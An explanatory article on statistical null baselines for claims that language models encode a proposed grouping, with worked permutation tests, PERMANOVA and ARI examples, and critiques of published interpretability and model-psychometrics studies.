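# Null baselines for claims that language models encode a proposed structure

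## What it means to claim that a model encodes a grouping

Researchers who study large language models often propose a grouping of the inputs, such as by the writer's personality type or by whether a prompt is a test or a real request, and report that the model's answers or internal activity follow that grouping. A null baseline is the score that the same analysis gives when the claimed structure is absent by construction. Without one, a reader can't tell whether a high score reflects the proposed structure or whether many other groupings of the same inputs would score as high.

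Suppose a researcher collects 200 requests for advice and sorts them into four invented types, with 50 prompts each: people who want permission, comfort, a plan or an argument. A model answers all 200. It responds to the "plan" prompts with long numbered lists and to the "comfort" prompts with short, gentle paragraphs that contain few facts. The differences are large, and the researcher writes that the model encodes four kinds of advice-seeker.

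Suppose that most of the comfort prompts concern illness and break-ups, and most of the plan prompts concern money and moving house. A model that doesn't represent what advice-seekers want would produce much the same pattern, because writing about mortgages contains more numbered lists than writing about grief. The researcher's claim may still be true, but the data so far provide little evidence either way, partly because "encodes" can mean several different things.

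### Inputs, layers, representations and probes

The toy researcher has looked only at prompts and answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, calls this behavioural study, which treats the model as a black box. The alternative is to record what happens inside the model between prompt and answer.

A model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes an update and adds it to the list. Write $h_0(x)$ for the starting list for an input $x$ and $u_k(x)$ for the update from layer $k$. After layer $\ell$ the list is

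$$h_\ell(x) = h_0(x) + u_1(x) + u_2(x) + \dots + u_\ell(x).$$

This vector of internal activations is the representation of the input at layer $\ell$. In Llama-2-7B, a 32-layer model from Meta, it holds 4,096 numbers for each token, so an analyst who wants one vector per prompt has to take the last token's vector or average over all of them. The starting term of the sum, $h_0(x)$, comes directly from the prompt's tokens and stays in the sum at every layer unless a later update cancels it. This matters for groupings because the prompt's wording can directly affect any representation the analyst picks.

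A probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts a property of the input from the model's representation of it at a given layer. A linear probe, the usual kind, multiplies the representation vector by learned weights, adds a constant for each group and picks the group with the highest score. The researcher trains the probe on some prompts and tests it on others. If it predicts the property well on the test prompts, the property is decodable at that layer. The test prompts must be kept out of training because, with 4,096 numbers per prompt and 160 training prompts, a linear probe can fit practically any labelling of the training set perfectly, including a random one.

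A high decoding score shows that information is available in a model's representation, as *Beyond Decodability* (2026) puts it, but not how much that information shapes the representation. In the speech model wav2vec2-base, a probe at its best layer identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. These two figures don't show that the speaker's identity shapes the representation more than the speech sounds do.

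### Five claims and what could defeat them

"The model encodes four kinds of advice-seeker" might mean any of the five claims in the table below. They are listed from weakest to strongest, and each can be refuted in a different way.

| Claim | Baseline that could defeat it | The claim is in trouble if |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Responses differ between the groups | Random partitions: the same inputs dealt at random into groups of the same sizes | random groups differ about as much |
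| (b) They differ because of the proposed property | Matched controls: comparison inputs or groupings with the same topic, length, wording or format but without the property | the matched comparison shows the same difference |
| (c) The grouping is decodable from activations | Control tasks: a random but fixed label for each word type, which a probe can only memorise | the probe does nearly as well on the random labels |
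| (d) Training put it there | Untrained networks: the same architecture with some or all weights randomised | a probe on the untrained network does as well |
| (e) The model uses it to produce its output | Interventions with random directions: edits of the same size that have nothing to do with the grouping | random edits change the output as much |

A partition is a division of the inputs into groups that don't overlap, and claim (a) needs only that the proposed partition beat arbitrary ones. This is worth establishing, but it settles little. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, ran the equivalent test on activations. They summarised the internal activity of eight models solving maths problems from five sources, and let an algorithm cluster the solutions within each of the 40 combinations. In all 40, the clusters were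 tighter than every one of 200 random partitions with the same group sizes. But clusters that followed topic would have won too, and so would clusters that followed the length of the solution, if length leaves a trace in the activations. (The algorithm also looks for tight groups, so some advantage over random ones comes for free.)

The title of that paper makes a much stronger claim, of type (b), which Goudarzi and colleagues tested in other ways. In one test, they asked the models to solve the same problem by different approaches. Changing the requested approach moved solutions between clusters often enough to meet their criterion in seven of eight model conditions, while rewording alone mostly left them in the same cluster. This test gives evidence about approach that a comparison with 200 random partitions can't, because it changes the approach while keeping the problem the same.

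Claim (b) also comes back to haunt probes. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. Let $T$ be 1 when an input has the proposed property and 0 when it doesn't, and let $N$ do the same for a nuisance attribute that tends to accompany it, such as a topic. Now compare two scores:

$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + \alpha N, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

Under $s_2$, every input with the property scores at least 1 and every input without it scores at most $\alpha$. Both scores therefore rank every positive above every negative, which gives both a perfect AUROC, the share of positive–negative pairs ranked in the right order. However, changing only the topic changes $s_2$ but not $s_1$.

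Real probes sometimes behave like $s_2$. Klein trained probes to read a reviewer's opinion of a restaurant's service, using reviews in which the opinion of the food agreed with it 90% of the time. On Qwen2.5-7B, among probes statistically equivalent to the most accurate one, changing only the opinion of the food shifted the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the distance between good and bad service. So the five claims don't nest neatly. A grouping can be decodable, as in (c), even if the probe picks up something other than the proposed property, or if the grouping makes no difference to the model's answers.

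Claim (c) has a separate problem, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang raised as a question in 2019: does the representation encode linguistic structure, "or has the probe just learned the task?" For instance, a probe for grammatical category can succeed by recognising individual words and memorising which are nouns. Selectivity, the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, is a measure of this problem. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) quotes the question but disputes the distinction it draws.

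Even a selective probe does not settle (d), because a network with random weights still passes along much of its input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than chance at every layer of the language model BERT, but the paper's test could not distinguish them from probes on randomly re-initialised copies of BERT at any layer.

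Most readers take "encodes" to mean claim (e). *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of refusal, where a model declines a request. If activations at some layer predict refusal, the researcher may write that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes refusal, since something else in an earlier layer could drive both the activations and the refusal. To support a stronger claim, the researcher has to edit the activations and see whether refusals change. Even then, the finding covers only the tested conditions and doesn't show that the edit targeted the model's only refusal mechanism.

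Interventions need baselines as much as probes do, because a hard enough push in almost any direction will change a network's output. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied whether models' explanations of their answers draw on a planted hint. In the strongest case, the direction that carried the hint clearly beat a random direction with matched geometry, but a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the hint direction's effect. A random direction is therefore the minimum control, and sometimes it isn't enough. When an intervention fails its control, Eftekharizadeh describes the model's use of the information as "not established", which is a weaker claim than that the model doesn't use it.

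Some philosophers would reserve the word "represents" for something like (e). *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria that Harding proposed in 2023, one of which is that the system must use the information in an activation pattern to perform its task. In machine learning, a representation is just the vector, whether or not anything downstream depends on it. Switching between these two senses causes a good deal of confusion.

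### Null hypotheses, and why "above chance" is weak

A null hypothesis states that a particular structure is absent, and is specific enough to predict what scores an analysis would give if that were true. One example is "The four labels have nothing to do with the prompts." To test it, a researcher can shuffle the labels many times, rerun the analysis each time, and see where the real score falls among the results. The permutation p-value is the share of all scores, including the real one, that are at least as high as the real one. Shuffling the labels doesn't test a different null hypothesis, such as "The answers differ by topic and by nothing else," so rejecting the first doesn't reject the second. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same point about null hypotheses in general and asks researchers to report which one they chose.

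Most papers report that a probe beat random guessing. In the example of the four kinds of advice-seeker, suppose that a probe assigns 60% of held-out prompts to the right type, where guessing would get 25%. With 200 predictions, the standard error of a guesser's score is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 / 200}$, or about 3 percentage points, so the probe is more than eleven standard errors above chance. Luck doesn't explain this gap, but the gap only rules out the possibility that the representations are unrelated to the labels, which hardly anyone believed. If a classifier that only counts the words in each prompt gets 57%, the part of the result that might concern the model is 3 points, about the size of the standard error. Comparing the probe with guessing doesn't separate what the model computed from what was already in the input, even with a larger sample.

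Shuffled partitions can be just as weak a baseline. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) re-examines results, including some by its own authors, in which clusters of word representations separated hundreds of times more strongly than shuffled partitions did. The paper compares them with clouds of random Gaussian points that have the same covariance as the real representations (the same spread in each direction) but no linguistic structure. These clouds reproduced the separations to within a factor of 1.1 to 1.75. This null is strict because the linguistic categories themselves help create the covariance it copies, so the remaining factor is a lower bound on what the model learned.

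### Why groupings that people propose are so exposed

People who propose a grouping usually choose types they can recognise in text, then write or select examples that fit. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (Zhao, 2025), for example, sorts 636 sentences into seven tiers that run from "Collapse" (despair, self-blame) to "Unity" (compassion, peace). Sentences about despair and sentences about peace use different vocabularies, even when the writer avoids the obvious emotion words. A language model learns to predict words from their context, so its representations have to reflect which words occur together. We should therefore expect them to separate groups like these, whether or not the theory behind the tiers is any good.

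Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran published analyses with static word embeddings in place of a language model's activations. A static embedding gives each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that occur near it in a large body of text. A sentence's vector is the average of its words' vectors, so word order is lost, and no network processes the sentence.

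One of the analyses covered twelve emotions in short stories written by a language model, which was told not to name the emotion or use a direct synonym. The averaged word vectors still assigned 41% to 51% of held-out stories to the right emotion, against 8.3% for guessing. Excluding emotion words made little difference in human writing either. When Barenholtz removed every comment containing an emotion word or a synonym from a set of online comments labelled with 27 emotions, the average AUROC fell only from 0.79–0.82 to 0.78–0.81.

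Language models did better than static word vectors on several of these tests. Word vectors explained between half and three-fifths of the variance in the coordinates of places around the world, while probes on Llama-2-7B explained 87%. For distinguishing sentences about pain from matched controls, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.88 for word vectors and 0.91 to 1.00 for the 25 language models in the original study. Barenholtz doesn't conclude that the models lack an internal picture of the world. The remaining gap could reflect such a picture or richer word associations. For the four kinds of advice-seeker, the baseline is the score that averaged word vectors get on the same 200 prompts, which could be well above 25%.

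## Comparing the grouping with random groupings of the same inputs

A random-partition test can check the weakest of the five claims, that a model's responses differ between the groups. If random groupings of the same sizes separate the responses about as well as the proposed one, the data are no evidence that the labels matter.

In an invented example small enough to check by hand, a researcher takes two of the four types of advice-seeker, people who want permission (group A) and people who want a plan (group B), and writes four prompts for each. The model answers every prompt 100 times, and the researcher counts the refusals.

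| Group | Refusal rate for each prompt | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A (permission) | 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.4125 |
| B (plan) | 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.2250 |

The means differ by 0.1875, which looks like a lot: the model refuses group A almost twice as often.

### Running the test

1. Choose the grouping and the statistic before seeing any responses. Here the statistic is the difference between the two mean refusal rates, in either direction.
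2. Compute the statistic for the proposed grouping.
3. Keep every response attached to its prompt, and deal the labels out again at random, four As and four Bs.
4. Recompute the statistic. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.
5. Count how many random groupings score at least as high as the proposed one.

The group sizes stay the same in step 3 because the average of a small group varies more than the average of a large one, so changing the sizes would by itself change the spread of scores.

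With eight prompts there are only 70 ways to choose the four that carry label A, so the researcher can try them all. Putting the four most-refused prompts in group A gives the largest difference, 0.2125. The researcher's own grouping gives the second largest. Swapping A and B in either grouping gives the same difference in the opposite direction. So 4 of the 70 groupings are at least as extreme as the researcher's, and p = 4/70 = 0.057.

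If the researcher had predicted, before seeing the rates, that group A would get more refusals, only two splits would count, and p would be 0.029. Step 1 comes first because someone who picks the direction afterwards can choose whether p falls above or below 0.05.

Larger sets of prompts have far too many splits to try. Forty prompts in two equal groups have about 138 billion. The researcher then draws $B$ random groupings, counts the number $b$ that score at least as high as the proposed one, and computes the permutation p-value:

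$$p = \frac{1+b}{B+1}.$$

The 1 counts the proposed grouping, which is itself one of the possible groupings. If the labels mean nothing, its score is equally likely to take any of the $B+1$ places in the ranking, so the chance that $b$ or fewer random groupings match or beat it is $(b+1)/(B+1)$. Without the 1, the p-value would be $b/B$, which can be zero even though a p-value computed from all possible groupings cannot. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) gives an example from genetics. With 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if none had any effect, and no correction for running many tests would remove them.

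The formula also sets a minimum p-value. It is 1/101, or 0.0099, with 100 shuffles, and 1/201 with the 200 random partitions that Goudarzi and colleagues drew. All of their comparisons reached this minimum, so the p-values don't show whether the grouping beat the random partitions by a little or a lot.

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact only if every shuffle gives a new grouping, different from the original. Most software lets shuffles repeat, which makes the formula's p-value slightly too high. For a one-sided test with two groups of five and 100 shuffles, none of which reaches the observed score, Phipson and Smyth give the exact p-value as 0.0080.

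### Exchangeable units

For the same eight prompts, many researchers would instead pool the 400 responses in each group and compare 165 refusals with 90. The standard error of the difference in refusal rates is then 0.033, so the difference is 5.7 standard errors from zero. Chance would produce a gap that large about once in 80 million tries. The random-partition test gave a p-value of 0.057 for the same refusals.

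The pooled analysis wrongly treats each response as an independent draw from its group. Within the groups, refusal rates have a variance of about 0.0091 across prompts. If every prompt in a group had the same underlying refusal rate, sampling 100 responses from each would produce a variance of only about 0.0020. Most of the variation therefore comes from differences between prompts, and the researcher has only eight prompts. With 10,000 responses per prompt and the same refusal rates, z would rise to 57, while the random-partition test would still give a p-value of 0.057.

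Exchangeable units are items whose labels could be swapped with each other without changing anything if the null hypothesis were true. Here the units are prompts. If the labels mean nothing, any four of the eight prompts could equally well have been group A. Individual responses aren't exchangeable, because all 100 responses to a prompt share its label and its peculiarities.

An ordinary t-test on the eight refusal rates gives p = 0.032. It also uses prompts as units, but it assumes that the rates are normally distributed, and eight rates are too few to check this. The t-test and random-partition p-values fall on opposite sides of 0.05, which is a good reason not to give that threshold much weight. Both are millions of times larger than the pooled p-value.

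Psychologists who study language models have begun to warn against pooling a model's repeated completions. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that counting them as participants inflates the sample size, because they aren't independent in the way that different people's answers are. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends planning the sample around independent units, such as prompt conditions. A researcher with a fixed budget should therefore usually use more prompts and collect fewer responses to each. With three prompts per group, a comparison with random groupings can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.10, however many times the model answers.

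*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that a single response to a prompt can be far from what the model typically writes, so researchers who collect only one may mistake sampling noise for an effect of the prompt. A random-partition test on many prompts is still valid with one response each, but it will miss real differences more often than it would with several.

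Researchers can sometimes make the units exchangeable by design. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, studied whether two OpenAI models build more similar programs from a psychological theory when it is written as labelled instructions than when it is written as connected prose. Each stage of the experiment used 320 model calls, but Panossian treated each block of 20 calls as one unit, giving 16 units. A fair coin flip for each block decided which half got which format. The test went through all $2^{16}$ = 65,536 possible results of the flips, using statistics fixed before the flips.

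Programs that the two models built from the same theory were no easier to match up under one format than under the other. Scores ranged from 0.469 to 0.523, below the preset threshold of 0.80. One of 20 tests cleared its corrected significance threshold, but the effect was much smaller under the study's other scoring method.

A researcher who sorts prompts into types can't assign those types at random, because a type such as "wants permission" is a feature of the prompt and can't be changed while keeping the prompt the same. The researcher therefore has to assume that the prompts are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, and the write-up should include a sentence defending this assumption.

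### Prompts that share a template or a source

The assumption often fails because some prompts share an origin. Researchers may fill in one template several ways or take several prompts from the same forum thread. These prompts tend to get similar responses, whichever group they are in.

Researchers in brain imaging have a similar problem with measurements that aren't independent. *Multi-level block permutation* proposes treating a block of related observations as the exchangeable unit. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* distinguishes between shuffling labels only within each block, when every block contains both labels, and moving labels between whole blocks, when every block has a single label.

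Either rule can change the result for the eight prompts. If four templates each produced an A prompt and a B prompt, paired in the order of the table above (0.50 with 0.35, 0.45 with 0.25, and so on), the researcher may swap labels only within a pair, which allows $2^4$ = 16 arrangements. If instead two templates produced all the A prompts and two others produced all the B prompts, whole templates must move together, which leaves six arrangements.

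| Analysis of the same refusal rates | Units | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all responses | 800 responses | about 0.00000001 |
| t-test on refusal rates | 8 prompts | 0.032 |
| Random partitions of prompts | 8 prompts | 0.057 |
| Swaps within templates | 4 templates | 0.125 |
| Whole templates reassigned | 4 templates | 0.33 |

In the last two rows, the proposed grouping already gives the largest possible difference, with more refusals for the A version of all four templates, but the p-value still can't go below 0.125. Adding templates lowers this limit. Six templates that all differ in the same direction would give p = 0.031. When each template belongs to only one group, the researcher needs at least four templates per group to get below 0.05.

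If all the A prompts come from one source and all the B prompts from another, no shuffle can show whether the difference between them comes from the grouping or the source.

### Statistics for whole responses and for clusters

A refusal rate reduces each prompt to one number, but the advice-seeker claim is mostly about what the answers are like. Anderson (2001) introduced a suitable method, now called PERMANOVA, for ecologists, who often need to know whether whole communities of species differ between sites. The method needs only a distance between every pair of units. A researcher could turn each response into a sentence embedding (a vector meant to summarise a text's meaning), average the embeddings for each prompt, and measure the distances between these averages.

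Let $d_{ij}$ be the distance between units $i$ and $j$, with $N$ units in $K$ groups and $n_g$ units in group $g$. The total and within-group sums of squares are

$$SS_T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2, \qquad SS_W = \sum_{g=1}^{K}\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{\substack{i<j\\ i,j\,\in\, g}} d_{ij}^2,$$

and the test statistic, called pseudo-F, is

$$F = \frac{(SS_T - SS_W)/(K-1)}{SS_W/(N-K)}.$$

F is large when units in the same group are close together compared with units in different groups. The p-value comes from shuffling the labels, as before. Anderson suggests at least 1,000 shuffles for a test at the 0.05 level and 5,000 at the 0.01 level. For the eight refusal rates, with ordinary differences as distances, $SS_T$ is 0.125, $SS_W$ is 0.054 and F is 7.8. When two equal groups differ on a single number, F increases with the size of the difference in means, so p is again 0.057.

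Pseudo-F is meant to detect groups with different centres, but it can also give a significant result when groups differ only in spread. *Some solutions to the multivariate Behrens–Fisher problem for dissimilarity-based analyses* (Anderson, Walsh and colleagues, 2017) simulated pairs of groups with the same centre. When a group of 20 points had ten times the variance of a group of 60, the test gave false positives 44.6% of the time instead of the intended 5%. When the larger group was more spread out, the test gave no false positives in 1,000 simulations, so it would probably miss real differences between centres too. With 20 points in each group, the false positive rate stayed close to 5%.

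*Multivariate Behrens-Fisher problem*, a guide from the statistics software maker PRIMER-e, explains the false positives. The centre of a small, scattered group can be far from the bigger group's centre by chance, and this distance looks large compared with the narrow spread of points in the bigger group.

Responses from language models could easily fall into this pattern. Refusals tend to resemble one another, while answers to unusual requests can vary widely. The simplest protection is to use groups of equal size. Where this is impossible, Anderson and colleagues recommend replacing the denominator of F with $\sum_g (1-n_g/N)V_g$, where $V_g$ is the variance within group $g$, and using $SS_T - SS_W$ as the numerator. In the worst case above, this brought false positives down to 6.0%. (A difference in spread may be interesting in itself, but it supports a different claim from a difference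 in the typical response.)

Other studies work in the opposite order. An algorithm first clusters the responses without seeing the labels, and the researcher then checks whether the clusters match the proposed grouping. The usual measure of agreement starts from the Rand index (RI), which is the share of pairs of inputs that two groupings treat alike, either by putting both inputs in one group or by separating them. Two unrelated groupings will agree on many pairs, so the adjusted Rand index (ARI) subtracts the agreement expected by chance, $\mathbb{E}[RI]$:

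$$ARI = \frac{RI - \mathbb{E}[RI]}{\max(RI) - \mathbb{E}[RI]}.$$

*Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026), for example, uses it to check whether clusters of 68 word vectors recover six categories of meaning. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and random labels score 0 on average.

Adjusting for chance matters a good deal. For the eight refusal rates, the best division into two clusters separates the four highest rates from the four lowest, which agrees with the proposed grouping on six of the eight prompts. But the Rand index is 0.57 where chance would give 0.51, so the ARI is only 0.125. Of the 70 possible splits, 34 match the clusters at least as well as the proposed grouping does, so p = 0.49. The difference in means gave much stronger evidence from the same data because clustering discards how far apart the rates are.

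A low ARI can be informative when there is something to compare it with. Goudarzi and colleagues clustered the activity of models solving maths problems and found an ARI of 0.10 with the problems' topic labels. The same procedure applied to the text of the solutions gave 0.38, so the activity clusters match the topics less closely than the text clusters do. However, the activity summaries include only how strongly each part of the network responds and how sensitive it is to change. They leave out the pattern of activations, which could contain information about topic.

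### Reporting the size of the difference

A p-value combines the size of a difference with the number of units, so a trivial difference can be highly significant if there are enough prompts. The share of variance that the grouping explains, written $\eta^2$, is a more direct measure of size:

$$\eta^2 = 1 - \frac{SS_W}{SS_T}.$$

The share of variance that a grouping explains needs a baseline too, because even a meaningless grouping explains some variance. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the expected share for random labels as $(K-1)/(N-1)$, where $K$ is the number of groups and $N$ is the number of inputs. For eight prompts in two groups, that is 1/7, or about 14%. The share rises quickly with the number of groups, and for 40 questionnaire items in ten groups it averages 23%.

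The other useful comparison is with the best grouping that a clustering algorithm can find in the same responses. For the eight prompts, the three figures are:

- random groupings, on average: 0.14
- the proposed grouping: 0.56
- the best division into two groups: 0.72

The proposed grouping scores nearly three-quarters of the way from random groupings to the best possible one. This suggests that the distinction between permission and plan, or something correlated with it, is close to the main way these prompts differ. If the best possible grouping had explained 0.98, the proposed grouping's 0.56 would suggest that the researcher had missed a more important distinction. These conclusions are tentative because there are so few prompts.

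The best grouping, which separates the four highest refusal rates from the four lowest, shows how large the difference between groups could be, but its p-value is uninformative. Because it is chosen to have the largest difference, it gets the smallest possible p-value, 2/70, for almost any eight refusal rates. A researcher who finds a grouping by looking at the responses has to test it on new prompts.

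### Cultural alignment, values and personality

Several published claims about the character of language models have weakened under checks like these. Studies of cultural alignment ask a model questions from human opinion surveys and report which countries' answers resemble the model's. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether such results reflect the model or the survey. They grouped a model's answers by features of the question that shouldn't matter and compared those groupings with 10,000 random groupings of the same sizes. If a model had stable cultural views, grouping its answers by an irrelevant feature should do no better than chance.

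In one experiment, researchers gave five models 180 survey questions and either reversed the order of the answer options or asked for an option's number instead of its words. These changes frequently moved the average answer by more than the standard deviation between the human populations of different countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Trivial choices of format could therefore affect the results more than the cultural differences these surveys are meant to measure.

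In another experiment, the models judged pairs of job application letters, rewritten to express opposite cultural values such as individualism and collectivism. Changing the number of points on the rating scale shifted the ratings significantly on five of six cultural dimensions. Asking the model to explain its reasoning before rating did so on three. Every condition used the same letters, so swapping each letter's ratings between conditions would have suited the design better than shuffling all the ratings together. The claim of stability would probably still fail under that test.

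Khan and colleagues also had models answer a survey as if they came from each of 65 countries, and clustered the countries by their scores on six dimensions. Judged by the ARI, clusters based on one or two dimensions matched the clusters based on all six barely better than random clusters did. The same was true of the human data, so a narrow survey is a poor guide to a whole culture whether people or models answer it. The ARI rose above 0.8 as they added dimensions, but some of that rise is automatic, because larger subsets share more dimensions with the full set.

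Khan and colleagues' best-known result concerns whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, values human lives differently depending on nationality. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that it does, based on questions that forced it to choose between two options. Khan and colleagues also found a ranking of countries when they used a four-point scale without a midpoint. But when they added a "No preference" option, GPT-4o picked it for every pair, and all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50.

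This doesn't prove that the forced ranking is noise. A model might have a slight but consistent leaning that it expresses only when it can't abstain, much as a polite guest might. It does mean that "GPT-4o values some lives more than others" holds for one way of asking and fails for another, and the original claim was about the model in general. (The paper also gives p = 0.0 for a separate test of whether prompts can make models answer like people from a given country. If that test used the same 10,000 shuffles as the others, the smallest value it could support is about 0.0001.)

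Researchers often give language models questionnaires designed for people, find that a model answers items about the same trait similarly, and take this as evidence of a stable disposition. Song and colleagues gave eight open models a 40-item questionnaire on ten values and a 44-item one on the "Big Five" personality traits. They then compared how much variance the value or trait labels explained with how much randomly shuffled labels explained.

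The questionnaire results still supported the claim. On average, value labels explained 53% of the variance, against 23% by chance, and trait labels explained 49%, against 9%. However, for the smaller of two GPT-OSS models from OpenAI, value labels explained only 20%, less than chance.

To get closer to ordinary use, Song and colleagues then repeated the test on 104 real requests for advice or conversation, each with five possible replies. Human raters had already established which values and traits went with each reply, and the researchers computed how likely each model was to write each reply. Here the labels did no better than shuffled ones (median p = 0.60 for values and 0.73 for traits). A model that rated itself as forgiving on the questionnaire didn't consistently favour the forgiving replies.

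When Song and colleagues used people's ratings of the same replies, the value labels explained 8.4% of the variance, against 2.3% by chance, so the replies weren't too messy to show such a pattern. Reply length could hide a modest effect of values, because the score was a reply's total log-probability, which falls with every added word. Scoring per token didn't remove the gap between the questionnaire profiles and the profiles based on replies.

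The most likely explanation is that the wording of the questionnaire items reveals what they measure. An item about having "a forgiving nature" almost names its trait. When Song and colleagues rewrote the personality items to describe behaviour without the obvious words, the variance explained by the trait labels fell from 49% to 24%, with a drop in all eight models. For values, it fell from 53% to 43%, with a drop in only five of the eight, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker there.

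Human traits may be the wrong grouping for language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) looked for traits in the models' own answers and found five, including verbosity and guardedness. None of them correlated significantly with the Big Five after correction for multiple tests. The five traits reappeared when the researchers split the data in half, which is better evidence than a comparison with random groupings of the same data, because the second half played no part in choosing the traits. But direct questions and scenarios about the same candidate traits ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07.

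Groupings that researchers find by looking at responses can be just as fragile. An earlier paper reported that language models' metaphors about time fall into two clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) collected 750 new metaphors, 50 from each of 15 models, and didn't find the two clusters again. A standard criterion for choosing the number of clusters gave 42 or 44, depending on the embedding. When a language model labelled what each response compared time to, one comparison appeared in about four-fifths of the responses, and many rarer ones also appeared. The models were still strikingly repetitive, so the broader complaint about sameness partly holds.

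## Ruling out topic, wording, length and format

Beating a shuffled-label control shows only that the labels and the representations are related. That is true of almost any grouping someone made by reading the texts, because the labels also correlate with topic, vocabulary, length or style.

### Seven tiers of states of mind

Zhao's study of "state of mind" tiers has several good controls but does not test the most obvious rival explanation. Its 636 sentences fall into seven tiers, from Collapse, the lowest ("I can't stop blaming myself for what happened"), through Striving, Conflict, Activation, Growth and Clarity, to Unity, the highest ("Love doesn't ask why; it simply shines"). Each sentence also has a score from −5 to 5 for its place on this spectrum.

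Zhao trained linear probes to predict both the score and the tier from five representations. Four came from sentence-embedding models and the fifth from layer 24 of Alibaba's chat model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. As a text-only baseline, Zhao trained the same kinds of probe only on counts of words and word pairs, with rarer ones weighted more heavily (TF-IDF).

The table gives results on held-out sentences. $R^2$ is the share of the score's variance that the probe explains. The last two columns come from another experiment, described below.

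| Representation | Tier accuracy | Score $R^2$ | $R^2$ without the score direction | $R^2$ without a shuffled-score direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.729 | 0.791 | 0.499 | 0.789 |
| MPNet | 0.718 | 0.743 | 0.400 | 0.740 |
| MiniLM | 0.664 | 0.634 | 0.262 | 0.632 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 0.723 | 0.758 | 0.439 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, layer 24 | 0.615 | 0.781 | 0.273 | 0.776 |
| Word counts only | 0.473 | 0.444 | – | – |

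Zhao then shuffled the labels 200 times and retrained the probes each time. No probe trained on shuffled labels did as well as the one trained on the real labels, for either the score or the tiers, so the permutation p-values for all five representations were at their minimum of 1/201, or 0.00498. Seven groups of sentences about seven different sports would very likely have produced the same p-values, so this test does not rule out topic.

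The word-count baseline is more informative. It did much worse than the five representations, and Zhao reasonably concludes that word statistics alone are unlikely to explain the results. But word counts still reached more than half of the chat model's $R^2$, even though they were at a disadvantage. Each probe had about 500 training sentences, so many words in the test sentences would have been rare or missing in training. A classifier that only counts words has no information that "hopeless" resembles "despairing", whereas an embedding model has learned this from far more text. Averaged static word vectors, which Barenholtz used, would have been a fairer test of vocabulary.

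In a further experiment, Zhao took the direction in each representation that best predicted the score, removed every sentence's component along it, and trained new probes. $R^2$ fell sharply. Removing a direction fitted to shuffled scores changed almost nothing, so the drop depends on which direction is removed. The real direction accounted for only 1.6% to 4.8% of the total variance. This is good evidence that something related to the score lies largely along one direction, but not evidence of what that something is.

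Zhao's own caveats are sensible. The sentences are short, in English and written for the experiment, and the tiers are a working scheme with no clinical standing. The results hold "under this annotation framework", and Zhao leaves larger corpora, natural dialogue and alternative taxonomies to future work. (Zhao also chose layer 24 because it fitted the annotations best in a preliminary sweep, which raises a separate problem of selection.)

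Plain sentiment is the most important alternative taxonomy here, because the tiers run from despair to peace and therefore also from negative to positive. If a sentence's positivity correlates with Zhao's score at $r$, a linear probe on a representation that contains only positivity will reach an $R^2$ of $r^2$. A correlation of 0.89 would be enough to produce 0.79, the best result in the table. Sentiment would also explain why the probes mostly confused neighbouring tiers, which Zhao takes as a sign of a graded spectrum. Zhao intended the tiers to capture more than "emotional valence alone", but none of the analyses separates the tiers from valence.

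Sentiment is a serious alternative explanation. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) used an algorithm to divide representations of emotional comments into two clusters. In all seven models, the division was related to whether the comment was positive or negative, although neutral and ambiguous comments prevented a clean split. The centres of the emotion categories also varied in more than two dimensions, so sentiment was a large part of the structure but not all of it.

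### Shuffling within strata

A shuffle can test a sharper null hypothesis if labels may move only between inputs that are already alike in the ways that might explain the result. The procedure is:

1. List the attributes that could produce the result without the proposed property, such as topic and length, and measure them from the text alone.
2. Sort the inputs into strata, for example prompts about money that are 20 to 40 words long.
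3. Shuffle the labels within each stratum and rerun the whole analysis. Repeat many times.
4. Compute the permutation p-value as usual.

The null hypothesis is now "Among prompts with the same topic and similar length, the labels have nothing to do with the representations."

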